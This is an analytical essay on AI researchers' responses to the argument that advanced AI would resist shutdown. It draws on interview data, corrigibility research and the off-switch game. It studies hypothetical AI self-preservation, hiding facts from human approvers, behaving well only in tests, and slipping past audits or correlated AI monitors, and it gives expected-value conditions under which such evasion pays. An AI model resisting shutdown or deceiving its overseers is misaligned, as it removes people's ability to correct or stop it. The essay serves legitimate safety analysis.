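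The groups are too small to support explanations for these differences, such as that safety researchers know the argument better or that roboticists are more aware of how badly machines cope with the physical world. With only eight roboticists, one different answer would have changed their figure by more than 12 points. Even the 18-point gap between computer vision and near-term safety is no larger than chance often produces in groups of 19 and 17 people. The groups also overlap, because many researchers work in more than one field.

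The results also depend on how the team sorted people into fields. When it used a second method, based on how the researchers described their work in the interview, the share of applications researchers who agreed with the shutdown argument rose from 58% of 19 people to 74% of 23. Among deep learning researchers, it fell from 68% of 25 people to 60% of 10. Gates called the field comparisons "chaotic" and didn't trust most of them, and I would ignore them.

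Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to agree. The correlation between university rank and answers to the shutdown question was 0.24 among 68 people, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The p-value was 0.047, which means that a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in 21 if the two were unrelated. The team tested about thirty background characteristics against the answers to this question, and only university rank had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for a result worth noticing. With that many tests, we should expect one or two to fall below it by chance.

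The relationship looks stronger when the measure is agreement with both arguments, which Gates considered more reliable than either question alone. The correlation is then 0.37, with a p-value of 0.002. Gates noted that these figures are not corrected for the number of comparisons. A simple correction for thirty tests would raise the p-value to just over 0.05, so the result is interesting but uncertain. Those who agreed with both arguments also tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers. Gates took this as a sign that top researchers are more sympathetic to the arguments. Neither age nor working in academia or industry made much difference.

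Most of the researchers (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates described the link between knowing these terms and accepting the risk arguments as weak but fairly robust. People who knew either term were also more likely to agree with the shutdown argument specifically, but neither correlation had a p-value below 0.1. It is unclear whether reading about safety persuades people or whether people who find the arguments plausible read more about safety. Even so, 30 of the 55 people who agreed with the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment.

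The clearest difference was between people who expected AGI and those who didn't. The 73 of 97 who said at some point that it would happen agreed with the shutdown argument more often than the others (correlation 0.27, p = 0.012). How soon they expected AGI had no clear effect. People who expected it in 50 to 200 years seemed to agree most about shutdown, but they were among the less likely to agree about alignment, and the team warned against reading much into such noisy data.

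Most people who accepted the shutdown argument expected AGI, but many who expected AGI still rejected the argument. Gates concluded that believing AGI will happen is close to a prerequisite for worrying about the risks. The wording of the question may be part of the reason, because it is about what highly intelligent systems will do. A researcher who thinks nobody will ever build one can call the argument invalid without disputing any of its steps.

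## The objection that nobody would build it that way

Fifty-one of the researchers said at some point that the shutdown argument was invalid. One of the two most common reasons they gave was that nobody would design the loss function that way. The study's written findings don't include a count for this reason, and the tag for it covers two claims. Only the claim that a sensibly designed system would have no incentive to avoid shutdown contradicts the argument about incentives. The other claim is that the system might have this incentive without causing a problem.

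Engineers choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, but they have less direct control over the resulting system's goals. Training adjusts a system until it scores well, and systems with quite different goals can earn the same score. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the fear that this process will produce a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high reward. So an engineer can be right that no colleague would write resistance to shutdown into a loss function, and still end up with a system that resists shutdown. The objection is easier to test when the researcher making it describes a specific design.

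### A better goal, or no wish to survive

The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig*, who found it ridiculous that a CEO robot would maximize profit, suggested "individual happiness within the company or within the population on the whole" as the goal instead. This is a better goal, but a robot that is off can't pursue it either, and the value of the goal doesn't affect the result of the coffee calculation.

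A better goal can also help by giving people less reason to press the switch. If the robot does what everyone wants, and expects people to see that, its estimate of the chance of shutdown falls towards zero and its incentive to avoid shutdown disappears. But a few minutes earlier the neuroscientist had called it "very dubious" that a society or a company could ever agree on an AI's objective. They also compared the problem to image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture can completely change a network's answer. In a large system, they said, the number of small unintended consequences "essentially explodes many-fold".

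Gates didn't argue with the suggestion about happiness, and later in the interview called the neuroscientist "ahead of the game", because a system that optimizes for all of human values is in some sense what alignment researchers are aiming for. But Gates distinguished the image example from the shutdown argument, since a network that misreads an altered picture has made a mistake, while a system that avoids shutdown may be planning well for the goal it has. The neuroscientist answered that the example was only meant to show how easily things go wrong already, and that they expected "much, much, much worse" from general AI that interacts with people over long periods. Although the neuroscientist had said "I certainly wouldn't do this", they were still quite worried about what would happen if somebody did.

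A simpler version of the reply, that designers should just leave out any wish to survive, doesn't answer the argument, because the argument doesn't assume such a wish. Designers also can't be sure that a system lacks a survival instinct just because they didn't try to build one in. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests, and Carlsmith considers one possible explanation to be that training turned survival from a means into a goal in itself.

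Russell was impatient with replies that changed the example. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, after Zador brought up protector robots and force fields, Russell asked whether 2 + 2 stops being equal to 4 because changing one of the 2s to a 3 would give a different answer. That is a fair defense of a mathematical result. But engineers choose how to build a system, and a researcher who proposes a safer design is changing the argument's assumptions, so it is worth checking whether the conclusion still holds for each design.

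### Penalizing resistance

An obvious change is to subtract points for disabling the switch. In the coffee example, the penalty must be larger than 0.19, the gap between the two options.

In general, with V for the coffee's value, p for the chance of shutdown and c for the fraction of the value lost by disabling the switch, the penalty k must satisfy

k > V(p − c).

The penalty needed now depends on the value of the goal. If the coffee is worth 100 instead of 1, the penalty must exceed 19. It must also grow with the chance of shutdown, as the incentive does. A penalty that works for a robot on a small errand can therefore fail for a robot that has a more valuable job or is more likely to be shut down.

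Designers could avoid this calculation by making the penalty larger than the whole value of the goal, which is enough because the chance of shutdown can't be more than 1. But a huge penalty can make the robot useless. If the penalty is 1,000 and the robot estimates a one in a thousand chance of accidentally breaking the switch on its way to the kitchen, the expected penalty is 1. That is more than the 0.80 it expects from fetching the coffee, so it stays where it is.

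The penalty also covers only the actions its designers thought of. Gates's CEO AI leaves a fact out of a memo and never touches its switch, so a rule against disabling switches doesn't apply. If leaving out the fact reduces the robot's payoff by 0.02, to 0.98, the robot chooses that option however large the penalty for tampering. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a system still pursuing the outcome looks for the closest route the rule leaves open.

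A broader rule that penalized anything making shutdown less likely would also penalize good coffee, since people rarely switch off a robot they are pleased with. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate acceptable ways of keeping people satisfied from manipulative ones, which is much harder than protecting a switch. In 2019, LeCun proposed safeguard terms that people could extend when something went wrong. This would let designers add a term penalizing the memo, but only after they had noticed what it left out.

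### Paying the robot to accept a shutdown

Designers could instead reward the robot when someone switches it off. This addresses the argument directly, because a shutdown no longer has to lower the robot's score.

If the reward for being switched off is r, leaving the switch alone now yields 0.80 + 0.2r, because the robot has a 0.8 chance of delivering the coffee and a 0.2 chance of collecting the reward. Disabling the switch still yields 0.99, so r must be more than 0.95 for the robot to leave the switch alone. But if r is more than 1, the robot gains more from being switched off than from delivering the coffee. With a reward of 2, for example, it does best by pressing its own switch at once, or by frightening somebody into pressing it. The robot fetches the coffee and leaves its switch alone only if the reward is between 0.95 and 1.

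That range exists only because disabling the switch carries a penalty. Without that penalty, the reward would have to be exactly 1, and even then the robot would have no preference between leaving the switch alone and disabling it.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky analyzed this kind of reward in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called a system corrigible if it doesn't resist when its operators correct it or switch it off. When the system is shut down, it gets exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the example that reward is 1, so the robot gets 1 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it, and it has no reason to interfere.

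The robot also has no reason to keep the switch working. If a wire comes loose, its expected utility is 1 whether or not the switch is repaired. If the repair would lower that by even 0.001, the robot does better by leaving the wire alone. For the same reason, a robot that builds a second robot to help with the coffee gains nothing by giving the second robot an off switch.

The reward for being switched off must also match what the robot expects to get if it keeps running. If the designers set the reward at 0.9 because they think the robot expects 0.9, but it expects 1, leaving the switch alone yields 0.98 and the robot disables it. If they set it at 1.1, the robot tries to get itself switched off. The designers would have to change the reward whenever the robot learned something new about its chances.

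Soares and his colleagues wanted a system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, passes the same behavior on to any system it builds, and otherwise does its job well. They examined several ways of writing such a goal, and none met all these requirements.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the difficulty is more general. He proved that agents satisfying a few seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Thornley proposes dropping one of the conditions, that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His agent prefers more coffee to less when two futures are the same length, but has no preference between a short future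 and a long one.

Having no preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will choose whichever comes with an extra ten dollars, but someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if ten dollars is added to one of the careers. A robot that lacks a preference in this way wouldn't give up coffee to make its future longer, and small errors in a payment wouldn't sway it either way. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents along these lines in small grid worlds. It is much harder to say whether the method would work for a system that can run a company.

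### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell's own answer is to make the robot uncertain about its goal. In 2017 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues published a model of this idea called the off-switch game. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can go ahead with an action, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

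Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +50 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −50.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10.
- Doing nothing yields 0.
- Proposing the action to a human who never makes mistakes yields 0.6 × 50 = 30, because the human approves the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot gains 20 by leaving the decision to the human. The switch is now useful to the robot, which expects people to press it only when the robot is about to do harm.

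The result holds whatever the robot's beliefs about the action's value, as long as the human never makes mistakes. Such a human blocks the action when its value is negative, making the outcome zero, and allows it when its value is positive, so waiting never lowers the robot's expected value. If the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better. This seems to fully answer the coffee argument, and it is the most precise form of the claim that designers would build the system differently.

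But people make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Proposing the action then yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 50 − 0.4 × e × 50, or 30 − 50e. This is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4, so a robot with these beliefs will defer even to a very unreliable human.

A robot is less willing to wait when it is more confident. Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. In one version, from Russell's 2019 book, Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. In another, the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. The table adds an even more confident robot.

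| The robot's belief about the action's value | Acting at once | Asking a faultless human | Human error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 (60%) or −50 (40%) | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Anywhere from −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

The limit depends on how much harm the robot expects a correct refusal to prevent, relative to the good it expects a mistaken one to prevent. When Rob is 90% sure about the hotel, Alice adds only 0.5 to the expected value even if she makes no mistakes, and an error rate of just over 1% cancels that gain.

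Neth thinks errors of this size are realistic. Rob might mishear Alice, and she might lie about what she wants or deceive herself. Designers could program Rob to ignore these possibilities, but Neth doubts anyone would want such an assistant. A system that can't account for people sending misleading signals would be bad at many real tasks, including playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

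Neth also disputes the idea that a robot will always want to learn what people think. The statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but the result holds only for an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Perfect updating is often too hard to compute, so real systems would have to approximate it. Neth argues that a system that allows for its own mistakes can sometimes have good reason to refuse free information, and so can a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which some designers might consider a sensible precaution.

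Even a robot that always wants information may not defer to people. If Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, Rob, the robot, does no worse by listening to her first, as long as it can still book the hotel after she says no. If Rob lets her decide, it loses that option. Rob would be willing to hear her opinion and then ignore it, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob to overrule Alice when she often makes mistakes, Rob seldom does, and Rob's initial beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers give a machine the wrong goal, and giving it the right initial beliefs about human preferences may be just as hard as giving it the right goal. A robot like Rob is least likely to let people switch it off when it is confident and wrong, which is when they most need to.

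Neth concedes that such a robot might still defer almost all the time. He answers that one failure could be irreversible and that there is no good reason to assume failures would be extremely rare. His objections defeat the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but they don't show that an uncertain robot is as bad as the original coffee robot. The coffee robot gains nothing from being switched off and would disable its switch in cases where Rob would still ask.

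### Training for obedience

A working engineer might find these formulas irrelevant, because nobody writes down a modern system's goals as a list of rewards and penalties. Developers train the system on examples and feedback, so they could simply train it to accept being switched off.

This reply addresses the argument, but developers can observe only how the system behaves in training. Suppose trainers catch 95% of the coffee robot's attempts to tamper with its switch and turn it off each time. Disabling the switch then yields about 0.05, against 0.80 for leaving it alone. A robot can pass this training by learning never to touch the switch or by learning not to touch it when people are watching. Robots that learned either rule will behave alike until the chance of getting caught falls below about 0.19, as it might in a building without cameras.

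In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar worry with Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. An AI trained not to steal might only learn not to get caught, and start stealing once nobody could punish it. Alexander asked whether Yudkowsky thought this was overwhelmingly likely or just couldn't rule it out. He noted that most children come to accept moral rules as their own, but wondered whether evolution had prepared them to understand punishment this way, in which case an AI might not do the same.

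Carlsmith is more hopeful about training. Today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, and trainers can build on them. He thinks fairly basic training methods have worked well, and that the good behavior carries over reasonably well to new situations. He also complains that people who worry about AI count each alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many uneventful cases as evidence that it is easy.

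That complaint is fair, but cases where a system doesn't resist shutdown are weaker evidence when it has little chance of getting away with resistance, because a robot that only avoids getting caught would also behave well. Obedience training also hasn't been fully reliable so far. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* says that some of the most advanced AI agents resist shutdown even when people tell them not to.

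Training a system to hold firmly to good values may also make it harder to retrain. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed an example in a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. In experiments by the AI company Anthropic, a model tried to protect its trained values from modification, which Shah thought was arguably what its developers had trained it to do. Gates's question covered limits such as retraining as well as shutdown. Training for obedience therefore has to include obedience to people who want to change the system.

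### Systems without long-term goals

LeCun pointed out in 2019 that the coffee robot has no incentive to prevent its shutdown after it delivers the coffee. Designers could limit that incentive by giving systems only short, narrow jobs.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch the robot off in any given hour. If an errand takes an hour, disabling the switch is worth the loss of 0.01. If it takes five minutes, the chance of shutdown is about 0.018, so disabling the switch is still slightly better. If it takes one minute, the chance is below 0.004, and the robot should leave the switch alone. A robot that counts only the current errand has no reason to protect its chances of completing the next one.

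Bostrom himself limited the argument to systems whose final goal extends some way into the future, and this reply applies only to systems without such a goal. It works for short jobs, but customers will also want systems for longer ones, such as running a company, which Gates had asked the researchers to imagine an AI doing.

Carlsmith offers a better defense, which doesn't require every job to be short. He distinguishes systems that follow instructions safely from what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, which has such perfect values that people could safely let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith accepts that current methods can't produce a sovereign AI, because a small error in its values could be disastrous under extreme optimization. But he thinks developers should aim for the instruction-following systems instead, and that these don't need long-term goals of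 their own.

Such a system rejects certain actions because of what they are. The coffee robot, by contrast, compares 0.80 with 0.99 and picks the larger number, and a penalty only changes one of the numbers. A robot of the kind Carlsmith has in mind would refuse to disable the switch, much as an honest employee doesn't work out the expected profit before refusing to forge a signature. The robot could still care about coffee and plan how to get it.

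Carlsmith argues that this approach leaves more room for error, because the system's motives can be strange as long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it meets. He compares this to image recognition, the neuroscientist's example from 2022. Carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool image-recognition networks, yet the networks can be reliable enough for practical use. The neuroscientist saw the altered pictures as a warning about larger systems, while Carlsmith takes the networks' everyday reliability as grounds for some hope. The comparison is less reassuring for shutdown, though, because a capable planner with a reason to stay on might look for the unusual cases in which its refusal to act unsafely fails.

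Carlsmith admits his approach leaves several problems unsolved. A system with even some long-term goals might find a way to pursue them that its rules don't forbid. It might also pretend to share the motives its trainers want, or behave well in training and badly in its first truly dangerous situation. He thinks relying on machines smarter than people, with alien motives, to turn down chances to take power would be "extremely dangerous", though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

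Proponents of the shutdown argument also have to show that the systems people are likely to build will have goals that lead them to avoid shutdown. Researchers who make this reply don't have to prove that a safe design exists for every purpose. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defenses of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will seek power and disempower humanity. A weaker claim could still be true, such as that some systems with long tasks will have a reason to avoid being switched off.

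Carlsmith's defense is limited because he wants AI systems to avoid long-term goals "except insofar as it is implied by safe instruction-following". If an owner tells an AI to run a company profitably for ten years, the instruction gives it a long-term goal, and a shutdown in the second year would interfere with that goal. Designers can still build a system that refuses to resist shutdown. But leaving long-term goals out of the original design no longer removes the incentive to resist, so safety depends on whether the system keeps refusing.

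## The objection that humans would keep watch, and rarer replies

One of the two most common objections to the shutdown argument in 2022 was that there would be oversight "by humans or other AI", as *Interviews* puts it, to prevent a system from resisting shutdown. The other was that nobody would design a system's goal in a way that gave it a reason to resist. By oversight, researchers could mean at least four safeguards: a person approves each important step, testers find the fault before release, other AI systems keep watch, or someone cuts the power.

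Some researchers probably had no particular safeguard in mind. In a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that most interviewees hadn't thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead, and that the conference researchers generally argued less carefully than the five hand-picked experts.

Oversight helps by making resistance to shutdown fail, or by making failure so likely that resistance isn't worth trying. It doesn't remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, because people who are ready to press the switch make a shutdown more likely.

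### A person approves each step

The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* discussed this safeguard just before the shutdown question. Gates had described a hopeful future in which a CEO AI checks in with people very often and gets their feedback fast enough to keep doing roughly what they want. The neuroscientist replied that people would also need to know how the system works, and that "we're nowhere near that". If a large system that nobody understands runs on "limited human feedback", they said, the list of possible problems is "very very long". Gates introduced the one-page memo story as "presumably one of those problems".

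In that story, the AI never breaks the "basic safety constraint" of human approval, but it decides what the memo contains. Approval protects the humans only if the AI can't predict which facts would make them refuse, or can't keep those facts from them. Either is hard to believe about a machine that can run a company, because it has to predict how customers and rivals will react, and it has to leave some of what it knows out of a one-page memo.

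An obvious improvement is to check the memo against the company's records. Suppose the plan is worth 1 to the AI if it goes ahead and 0 if people shut the AI down. An honest memo leads to a shutdown with probability p. If the AI leaves out the awkward fact, an audit finds the omission with probability q and people shut the AI down. Otherwise, they approve the plan.

- An honest memo yields 1 − p.
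- Leaving out the fact yields 1 − q.

The AI therefore does better by leaving out the fact whenever q is smaller than p. If people would reject the honest plan 30% of the time, an audit that catches 40% of omissions is enough to keep the AI honest. But if people would certainly reject the plan, even an audit that catches 95% of omissions doesn't deter the AI, because a 5% chance is better than none. The threat of an audit is therefore least effective for the plans that people would most want to stop. The audit would still stop 95 out of 100 such plans, and each discovery would warn people about the system. A researcher who expects good audits can reasonably expect most attempts to fail, but the AI could still have a reason to try.

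### Tests before release

Researchers also said that developers would test a system and fix its faults before anyone used it. Basic probability shows how well this works for ordinary faults. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 situations, 1,000 randomly chosen tests would miss it about 90% of the time, but 30,000 tests would miss it only about 5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as after release. If it can tell that it is in a test and foresee that failing would lead to a shutdown or retraining, it has a reason to pass, and running 30,000 tests instead of a thousand makes no difference.

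*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, compares the difficulty of judging an AI system by its behavior to two human cases. In one, a man who seemed "clean" was using drugs and had an unusually sophisticated operation for hiding it. In the other, King Lear had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters, but he had only seen how they behaved while he was in charge. A perfect lie detector would have exposed the drug user, but it might not have helped Lear, because a daughter could sincerely mean to treat him well and then change once she had power. An AI system could likewise behave well in every test without pretending, then behave differently when it first has a chance to take control.

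*A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, presents this as the fundamental difficulty in AI research. Developers have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment has to last after it becomes that powerful, in conditions they could never thoroughly test. This is a strong objection to relying on tests for a machine that could overpower everyone. It is weaker for the CEO AI, because developers could set up a fake company with a fact the AI might be tempted to hide, then check whether its memo includes that fact. They would learn something important if the AI hid it, but less if the AI reported it, since it may have recognized the test.

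### Other AI systems keep watch

The memo story is a weaker objection to this version of the reply. A human executive may have time for only one page, but another AI could read all the records behind it. In 2019, Rohin Shah guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they came to use human concepts. He thought even systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably use concepts people could understand, which would make oversight easier. For much stronger systems, he wanted to delegate the problem to AI.

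Extra watchers help most when they make different mistakes. If each one catches 80% of deceptions and their mistakes are unrelated, two will catch 96% between them and three will catch more than 99%. But if 10% of deceptions fool every watcher, perhaps because they all learned from similar data, no number of watchers will catch more than 90%. Developers would have to find out how many deceptions fool every watcher, and the watched system would have a reason to look for those deceptions.

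The shutdown argument also applies to AI watchers, because a watcher that is off can't catch anything. This does no harm if the watcher can stay on by doing its job well. But if reporting a serious problem would lead people to shut down the whole project, including the watcher, then the watcher has a reason not to report the problem. Designers can avoid this by giving the watcher a goal that reporting satisfies, but then they face the same design problem with a second machine.

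Some people in the field still put more weight on catching bad behavior than on preventing it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, claims that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Someone who holds both views can accept that some systems will have an incentive to resist shutdown.

### Someone cuts the power

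People can cut the power without understanding the system, as long as they notice that something is wrong, know where the system is running and are willing to turn it off. In the memo story, people are fully able to shut down the AI but don't, because nothing they read alarms them.

It may also be hard to know where to cut the power. According to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026), no actual red button can shut off AI. Companies could turn off individual servers, but very powerful systems run across many computers. AI companies are already building ways to stop AI in an emergency, but researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

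David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, doubted that people would be willing to shut AI systems down. Gates didn't ask him the shutdown question, but he brought up pulling the plug when he talked about risks. Drawing on the writings of Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, he described a future in which machines make most of society's decisions and people can't tell whether to trust them. In that future, it would be too "devastating economically to turn off the total plug", and people with a stake in the system would push aside anyone who called for a return to human control.

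In 2023, the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy made a similar case on the podcast Clearer Thinking. After giving the usual shutdown argument, he offered what he called a "much nicer argument", that people won't press the button anyway. His reasons were that companies' valuations depend on deploying these systems widely, millions of people use them, and hobbyists run open-source versions on their own machines.

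Suppose that turning off a system would cost a company $50 million, and that a warning sign suggests a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage if it stays on. The expected damage is $20 million, so a manager who weighs only these costs would leave the system on unless the chance of damage rose above 2.5%. If most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, the manager might wait even longer.

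This is a good reply to someone who counts on being able to unplug the system, but it also weakens the shutdown argument. If people are very unlikely to turn a system off, p in the coffee example is close to zero, and the system gains almost nothing by disabling its switch. Duvenaud and Leahy describe a danger that doesn't require the machine to resist. A system that could foresee this might still have a reason to make itself hard to replace, and it would be difficult to tell whether it was doing that or just being useful.

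### The interactive guide and the rarer replies

A commenter on the first transcripts suggested listing the researchers' common arguments, with counterarguments and possible replies to those. Lukas Trötzmüller later wrote an interactive guide much like this with Gates, and *AI Risk Discussions website* announced it along with the full results. Trötzmüller had also interviewed 22 people in the effective altruism movement who were skeptical about AI risk or about the value of working on it, but the guide draws mostly on Gates's interviews.

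One of the guide's five chapters, "Instrumental Incentives", covers the shutdown argument. Readers first see the argument and say whether they agree. Those who disagree can choose from several objections, read possible counterarguments and mark whether they find them plausible. Most of the objections and many of the counterarguments come from the interviews.

This format makes it easy to find an answer to a common objection, but readers can't revise their objection after reading the answer, as an interviewee can. For example, the memo story is a reply to someone who trusts a human reader, but not to someone who then proposes an AI auditor. Trötzmüller had reservations about the rigor of some of the arguments. He and Gates also wondered whether giving readers a few options, followed by long texts against the one they chose, might make some of them more resistant.

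One less common reply was about whether a language model could carry out a plan at all. An interviewee code-named 7ujun asked how far GPT-3 could pursue the goal of any one "personality" when it had so many others, which challenges the premise that the system has a stable goal. One reader of the transcript answered that incoherence also makes a system worse at its job, so developers will try to remove it. Another argued that different personalities would often do the same thing, since almost anyone who woke up as the head of a company would start by dealing with the problem on their desk.

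The second answer fits the shutdown argument well, because staying switched on would help with many different goals. But a system that keeps changing its goals would struggle to keep up a deception for months, even if it could leave one fact out of a memo. The objection was reasonable for GPT-3 but is less convincing for a CEO AI, which couldn't run a company without sticking to its plans.

Some researchers said that one reason they didn't want to work on alignment was that they would first need to see examples of these problems in current systems. The neuroscientist wanted to be convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk within the next few years. These are sensible conditions for changing one's research plans, but someone can set them and still accept that a future system would have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

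### Misuse, other dangers and the type of AI

In 29 of the 97 interviews, the discussion of alignment and shutdown went further and produced at least one of three other replies.

| Reply | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Misuse is a bigger problem | 17 |
| AI is less dangerous than other large-scale risks | 11 |
| We need to know what type of AGI it is before we can discuss safety | 7 |

The numbers add up to 35 because some people gave more than one of these replies. They don't measure how common the views were among all 97 interviewees, since Gates had no standard question about them and others may have agreed without saying so.

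People who say that misuse or another danger is worse may be right, but that doesn't contradict any step of the shutdown argument. The neuroscientist, for example, began by worrying about government surveillance and military targeting, and thought that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to cause society to collapse. They still accepted the alignment argument completely.

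Duvenaud also worried about both runaway governments and a runaway process in which machines make themselves more powerful. He wondered why people in AI safety didn't talk more about the governments. He gave the example of North Korea, whose regime had lasted about 70 years without AI, and expected AI to make such control easier.

A researcher who thinks misuse is the bigger problem also has less reason to be confident in the two most common objections to the shutdown argument, that nobody would build a dangerous system and that the people watching it would step in. Both objections assume that designers and overseers want to keep people safe. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may not want them to be able to turn it off, and may deliberately leave out safeguards that a responsible company would include.

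The ranking matters for deciding what to work on. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) want the debate to concentrate on accountability instead of AGI. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but think extreme positions lead to weak analysis and worse governance. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that a risk as severe as human extinction needs special attention even when experts disagree about its probability. He also thinks threats to democracy and human rights get far too little attention.

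Bengio's position is more persuasive than a simple ranking, because the most likely danger isn't always the one that most needs extra work. The need for extra work also depends on how bad each danger would be, how many people are already working on it and how much they can achieve. None of the three shows whether a CEO AI would hide something from the people who could shut it down.

The seven people who asked what type of AGI was meant had a different kind of objection. They doubted that anyone could judge the argument without a description of the machine. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has similar doubts. According to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Future of Humanity Institute), he thinks most of the classic arguments rely on vague concepts such as "general intelligence" and on toy thought experiments, and that it isn't clear how much these should count as evidence.

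The neuroscientist thought general intelligence might need special chips whose circuits work as neural networks and can't run ordinary programs. A system that could run only on such a chip would be harder to copy, and people could cut its power more easily. But it would also have more reason to protect that chip, because no copy could finish its work.

Proponents can answer that the argument depends on what a machine can do, whatever its hardware. But someone still has to show that a particular machine meets the argument's conditions, and the seven were right that this is difficult before the machine exists.

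### Objections to the alignment question

Two common objections to Gates's alignment question were that designers will choose a sensible objective and that they will test the system and add safeguards before releasing it. Both are close to the leading replies about shutdown. Three other objections were common only for the alignment question.

One rarer reply was that perfect alignment isn't necessary. Duvenaud thought it wasn't possible, because every future will horrify someone and even one person isn't fully consistent about what would be good. He still thought some futures were much worse than others. A company can tolerate an AI CEO that cares slightly too much about profit as long as the board can correct it, but the shutdown argument is a reason to doubt that the board can.

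Another objection was that humans have alignment problems too, so the danger from AI is in some sense no worse than the danger from those problems. People put up with imperfect executives partly because boards can fire them and courts can send them to prison. The neuroscientist found the comparison less reassuring, because companies and governments already abuse people all over the world. The comparison also comes close to supporting the argument that AI systems will avoid being shut down, since executives hide bad news to keep their jobs.

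The last of the three was that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, a tag that covered very mixed answers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* takes the opposite view, that "AI safety will not be solved on its own". The neuroscientist's description of the field suggests that it might be if progress stalled. The neuroscientist said that companies make money from small improvements in performance, so researchers neglect the question of how their systems work. Gates expected researchers to put more effort into that question if there were a stall, and the neuroscientist said "you would certainly hope so".

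If developers monitor their systems for commercial reasons, they will probably fix the faults that make a product worse. An AI CEO that misunderstands its instructions loses money, and its owners will want to know why. But one that leaves awkward facts out of its memos may make more money than an honest one, and its owners would then have no commercial reason to investigate.

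## How many researchers changed their minds

Nobody has published a count of how many researchers changed their minds about the shutdown argument. At least 15 people both accepted and rejected it during their interview, but the published totals don't show which answer came first. Researchers were, though, asked three broader questions about whether the conversation had made any difference.

| Question | When Gates asked it | Answers | Yes |
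|---|---|---|---|
| Have you changed your mind on anything? | During the interview | 58 | 24 (41%) |
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | July 2022 | 82 | 42 (51%) |
| Did it cause you to take any new actions in your work? | July 2022 | 82 | 12 (15%) |

None of the three questions mentions shutdown. A researcher who left the interview expecting AGI sooner could answer yes to all of them and still think that nobody would build a machine that resists being shut down.

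### During the interview

Gates combined the first question with one about how the person had found the interview. Twenty-four people said yes, 22 said no, and 12 gave answers that the taggers called ambiguous.

Gates thinks the 41% is too high, because people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially frustrated ones, often weren't asked. The share would be 25% (24 of 97) if none of the 39 people without an answer had changed their minds, and 65% if all of them had.

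The low figure is probably too low. Gates asked the question explicitly only in later interviews, so many people have no answer because they were interviewed early, not because of their attitude. The July follow-up hints that many of them were open to changing their minds. Of the people who replied to it, 32 had no answer on record about changing their minds, and about half of those 32 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The share was almost the same among the 50 who did have an answer.

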